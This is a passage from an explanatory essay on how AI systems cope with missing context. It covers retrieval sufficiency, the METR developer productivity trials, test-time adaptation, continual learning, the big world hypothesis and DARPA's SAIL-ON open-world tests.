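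One recent article would correct the model that still places Messi at Paris Saint-Germain. It supplies the missing fact Z, so the model can answer from P(Y|X, Z) instead of P(Y|X). But the model must also be able to infer what Z implies. A model trained on the parcel company's table without a depot column could not use the words "second depot". A language model given those words and last month's delivery records could infer that such parcels usually arrive late.

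Retrieval and tools therefore address missing context, as long as they can reach a record that contains it. As Lysford accepted in 2026, they weaken the strong version's first premise, that a trained system can't obtain facts its training left out. They do less to weaken the second, that the system couldn't recognise which facts are relevant. A similarity search finds passages that resemble the question, and the decisive fact may not resemble it. A search for why the fish in a river are behaving oddly would return passages about fish and water, but probably not an official's credit card debt.

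### When the retrieved text is not enough

A system with retrieval can fail because the retrieved text lacks the answer or because the model misuses the text. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate these causes in *Sufficient Context* by calling a text sufficient if it supports a definite and plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

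The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each text was sufficient to answer its question, and the model agreed with human judgements on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used the model to check three existing sets of questions. In Musique, where each question combines two to four facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient text.

Retrieved text made the models less willing to decline a question:

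| Share of questions the model declined to answer | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, since a model that has found the answer should give it. But when the text was insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer. They also made a fair number of mistakes when the text was sufficient, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed all the errors.

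Refusing to answer whenever the text is insufficient would be too cautious, because the models answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. Joren and colleagues believe this was mostly because the models already knew the answer. In other cases a model filled a small gap from its own knowledge or guessed correctly between yes and no. The researchers therefore combined a rating of whether the text was sufficient with the model's own confidence, and had the system decline when the combined score was low. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, and the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

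All these models date from 2024, and current ones may handle insufficient text better. Such a check weakens the moderate version of the argument a little, because it can catch an omission before it causes a mistake. But it works only when the question makes clear what a complete answer would need. It also doesn't test whether the answer the text supports is true, since nobody has the true answer to compare it with when the system is in use. In the case of Lysford's river, the water commission's false readings would count as sufficient context to conclude that the chemistry had not changed.

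### Working out what is relevant

The relevance of a passage can depend on another document. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper reports. The task is to list everyone Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper describes an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. Nothing in the report links the corpse to Dracula, but the ship's log ends with the captain planning to tie his own hands to the wheel, and other entries describe a stranger on board who matches Dracula.

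The R3CON system reads every document twice. In the first round, a language model writes a note on what each document contributes to the task. In the second, it rereads each document alongside the notes on all the others, but without the earlier note on that document, which might be misleading. The model then designs a structure to suit the task, such as a table of deaths with causes and evidence, and fills it in from the documents. It answers by writing code to search the structure.

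R3CON found all 13 victims, while nine other systems, including some with retrieval, stored notes or tools, missed the deaths on the ship. On two benchmarks of questions about large document collections, it scored about 20 and 8 percentage points higher than the best of the nine. With a small open model, it also did better than Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code did with Claude Sonnet 5, at about a quarter of the cost. The developers ran these tests themselves, and a language model marked the answers. R3CON also reads every document twice, which would be impractical for a collection the size of the internet.

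R3CON's design comes from the theory of relevance realization, which holds that people work out what matters by interacting with their surroundings while pursuing a goal. Jaeger has used the same theory to argue that no algorithm can do this in general. R3CON shows that a program can revise its judgement of what is relevant as it learns more, which weakens the second premise of the strong version for facts that are in the collection. This doesn't refute Jaeger's argument, because people gave R3CON both the task and the documents.

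### Programmers and unwritten knowledge

Even in software projects, where a tool can read all the code, some knowledge is not written down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks from their own projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the paper's summary.

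Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved 20%, so users' impressions are evidently a poor way to tell whether a tool is helping.

DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, summarises the causes METR considered for the delay. One was "implicit repository context", the undocumented knowledge developers have of a project they know well. The AI tools lacked it, and one developer compared them to a new contributor who didn't yet understand the code. Another was the time spent checking and editing the AI's suggestions. The trial randomised access to AI but not how much information the AI had about a project, so it can't show how much of the delay came from missing knowledge.

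In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, with a plausible range from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the reported cut was 4%, with a plausible range from 15% less time to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR's data therefore lacks many of the cases where AI helps most.

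A blogger's re-analysis supports this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but it has only weak evidence of how much. Even a large speedup wouldn't show that the tools had acquired the unwritten knowledge, because better models may need less of it, for instance by running a project's tests to see what breaks.

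A search cannot find a fact that nobody has recorded, either because the event has not happened yet, as was the case with the death of Bella's father, or because the fact is only in people's heads. A system with suitable tools can sometimes create the record itself, for instance by asking a developer why a piece of code looks odd. The moderate version of the argument still holds when nothing prompts the system to ask.

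### Adapting to new inputs without labels

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, without giving it the right answers. In 2020 Yu Sun and colleagues proposed a version for images. During training, the network learns both to recognise objects and to tell how far a picture has been rotated. When a new picture arrives, the network trains on rotated copies of it, for which the rotation is known, before identifying the object. This extra training adjusts features that both tasks share. Tent, a method Dequan Wang and colleagues presented in 2021, instead makes small adjustments that increase the network's confidence in its answers on the new pictures.

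Both methods can help with blurred pictures or an unfamiliar camera, where the inputs have changed but the objects are the same. But they rely on an assumption about why the inputs changed. Suppose a model flags patients whose blood test reading is more than 10 above the hospital's average, which was 50 at the first hospital and is 60 at the second. If the second hospital's machine reads 10 too high, using the new average fixes the problem. If the patients there are sicker, using the new average makes the model miss everyone between 60 and 70. The unlabelled readings could be identical in both cases, as the grey hair figures were in the transportability example.

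Test-time adaptation therefore helps mostly with covariate shift, including some coverage gaps. It weakens the moderate version of the argument only when the change is visible in the inputs and the method's designers interpreted it correctly. If all the cats became dogs, the network could become more confident in the wrong answers.

### Continual learning and what it erases

If the correct answers arrive later, a model can learn from them. Continual learning, which updates a model throughout its use, can track changes in P(Y|X) that don't show up in the inputs. FLORA2, for example, tracked such changes.

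Updating a model can also worsen predictions that were already right. Suppose the parcel company predicts delivery times with two weights, a for every parcel and an extra b for rural ones. City parcels take two days and rural parcels five, so a = 2 and b = 3. A new motorway then cuts rural deliveries to three days, and for the next month the company handles only rural parcels. The model still predicts five days for them, so gradient descent reduces both weights equally, to a = 1 and b = 2. The rural prediction is now right, but the model predicts one day for city parcels, which still take two.

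Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which mixes old cases into the new training. If the company included some city parcels, training would settle on a = 2 and b = 1, and both predictions would be right. But replaying the old rural parcels would pull the rural prediction back towards five days, so the company has to know which of its old records still apply. Another common remedy is to penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

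An opposite problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, show that an agent's prediction error is the sum of two parts, averaged over time:

forgetting: I(future; Uₜ | Uₜ₊₁, Xₜ₊₁)

implasticity: I(future; Xₜ | Uₜ)

Here Uₜ is what the agent has stored at time t and Xₜ is its latest observation. I(A; B | C) measures how much B reveals about A to someone who already knows C. Forgetting is useful information that the agent had and then dropped, while implasticity is useful information in an observation that the agent failed to store. Both count only information about the future, so if the company stopped delivering in cities, losing what the agent knew about city delivery times would not count as forgetting.

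Continual learning works best when the missing context has lasting effects, as the second depot does. It is evidence against the strong version, because a system can recover from an omission without ever identifying the missing fact. It is much weaker evidence against the moderate version, because the model can adapt only after it has made mistakes and someone has reported them.

### A world bigger than the learner

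Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that an agent may need continual learning even if the world doesn't change. Their big world hypothesis, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes it, is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. According to Amii (2023), the research institute that hosted an early talk by Javed, such an agent can't represent the best way to behave, so it has to use an approximation that suits its present situation and keep updating it, which researchers call tracking.

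For example, suppose a delivery drone can store only one number for wind speed. It spends alternate months in a valley, where the wind is always 10 km/h, and on a hill, where it is always 30. The best fixed estimate is 20, which is wrong by 10 in both places. A drone that keeps relearning will be nearly right except just after each move. The wind in each place never changes, but a drone with room for one number has to keep adjusting as if it did. A drone that could store both numbers and detect its location could learn them once and stop.

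However large developers make an agent, it remains smaller than the world that contains it. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue this in *The World Is Bigger!*, using a formal model in which the agent is part of its environment. One environment that fits the model is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. Each cell changes according to its eight neighbours, and large patterns of cells can carry out any computation. An agent in this world is a finite patch of cells, so the grid is always larger. The patch and the rest of the grid affect each other only across the patch's border. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is in the same position as one that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many possible states.

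They also propose a goal for such agents, called interactivity. In their experiments, it is roughly the error an agent would make if it stopped learning, minus the error it makes if it continues. An agent does well by seeking out experiences that are new to it but it can learn to predict. Any agent that stops learning does worse, but this follows largely from the choice of goal, so it doesn't show that a system with a practical task, such as predicting sepsis, would lose much by stopping.

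Surprisingly, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity in the experiments, while deep linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, sustained it better as they got larger. If this holds for practical tasks, making today's networks bigger won't by itself make them good at continual learning.

Whether more memory helps depends on what happens to the size of the problem. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, studies a learner who must work out which of N possibilities is true from a stream of noisy clues, but who can only ever be in one of M memory states. When N is fixed, more memory always helps. The loss from wrong guesses is below

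K r^⌊(M−1)/N⌋

for some constants K and r, where r is less than 1 and the brackets mean rounding down. Every N extra memory states multiply this limit by r, so it shrinks quickly.

The result reverses if the number of possibilities grows at least as fast as memory. Even the best learner's success rate then falls towards zero, as long as no small group of possibilities has most of the probability and no clue is close to decisive. A learner with a million memory states and a million possibilities can do worse than one with a thousand of each. But if one possibility has half the probability, the learner can concentrate on it and be right about half the time.

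A limited learner can also do better by ignoring some possibilities. Suppose a mechanic knows that a car has one of three equally likely faults. Each clue points to the true fault half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time, and the mechanic's memory has only three states. With one state for each fault, the mechanic is right 50% of the time. If the mechanic instead ignores the third fault and uses all three states to separate the other two, the diagnosis is right almost 80% of the time when the car has one of those two faults and never when it has the third, which averages about 53%. So a gap in what a system considers may be a sensible use of limited memory, even though it causes errors in the cases left out.

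Leung borrows the terms "small world" and "big world" from Savage but uses them differently. In his model the learner knows every possibility from the start, so even his big worlds are small in Savage's sense. Which of them is true also never changes, so his theorem supports the claim that small agents do badly in big worlds, but not the claim that they must keep tracking. A task also needn't get harder when the agent has more memory. For a fixed task, such as recognising 1,200 species of insect, his first result is the relevant one.

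The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that capable models converge on the same picture of reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the hypothesis is true, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulator should work in the real world without further learning. Sutton and Javed disagree, arguing in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that no simulator can match the world's complexity, so agents must continuously update their approximations of it. They have founded Oak Lab to build such agents, so they have a commercial interest in being right.

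Models with fixed weights have also adapted more than the hypothesis might suggest. GPT-6 Astra learned new ARC-AGI-3 games from what it kept in its prompt, with every harness ARC Prize used. But a prompt has limited space, and what a model learns there is lost when the prompt is cleared, unless it is saved elsewhere.

### Rules that change without warning

Open-world learning aims to handle changes that the designer did not specify in advance, including new kinds of objects and new rules. In 2024, Mayank Kejriwal and colleagues described weak, semi-strong and strong forms of it. They argued that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that surprises make it better at handling later ones, much as infections prepare the immune system for later infections.

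Testing for this is awkward, because a change that the designer has prepared for is no longer unexpected. The American defence research agency DARPA tried to solve this problem in a programme called SAIL-ON, which ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built agents and six separate teams designed the tests (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to open-world AI*). The agents played games such as Monopoly and versions of Minecraft and Angry Birds, or recognised images and activities. At some point in a series of games, the testers changed something without telling the agent or its designers.

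The changes came in eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. The rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, captured pieces might return to the board after a delay, or all the pieces might move forward one square every three turns.

The testers compared each agent with a standard one that had no means of adapting. One measure was

agent's performance after the change / standard agent's performance before it

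Suppose the standard agent wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the adaptive agent wins 60% after it. The adaptive agent scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, or three quarters of the standard agent's original performance. A second measure divides the adaptive agent's performance after the change by the sum of both agents' performances after it, which gives 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. On this measure, a score of 0.5 would mean that adapting brought no advantage. The testers also recorded how quickly an agent detected the change and whether it had raised false alarms earlier.

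Holder and colleagues report lessons from the programme instead of overall scores. Agents could recover from a change without accurately detecting it, and some did well only because their approach never depended on what had changed. Identifying the type of change didn't significantly help agents adapt. These findings suggest that a system can sometimes cope with missing context without detecting that anything is missing. Agents that could act also had an advantage over image classifiers, because they could look for information and got feedback from each move, while the classifiers had to ask for labels.

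People who worked on the programme wrote this account, and they acknowledge that keeping the changes secret makes the results hard for outside reviewers to verify. They also found no way to measure in advance how difficult a change would be, so a good score on one set of changes is weak evidence of how well a system will handle the next.

Open-world learning addresses missing categories and changed rules, and success at it would weaken the strong version of the argument more than any other remedy would. The agent gets no hint that something is missing, so it must discover this and correct its behaviour during the game. But the testers chose every change, and each took place in a scored game where an agent could easily experiment. Even under those conditions, when Pinto and colleagues changed the physics in a version of Angry Birds, people adapted better than the AI agents tested. Those tests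 date from 2024 or earlier, and the agents in them were much less capable than current models.
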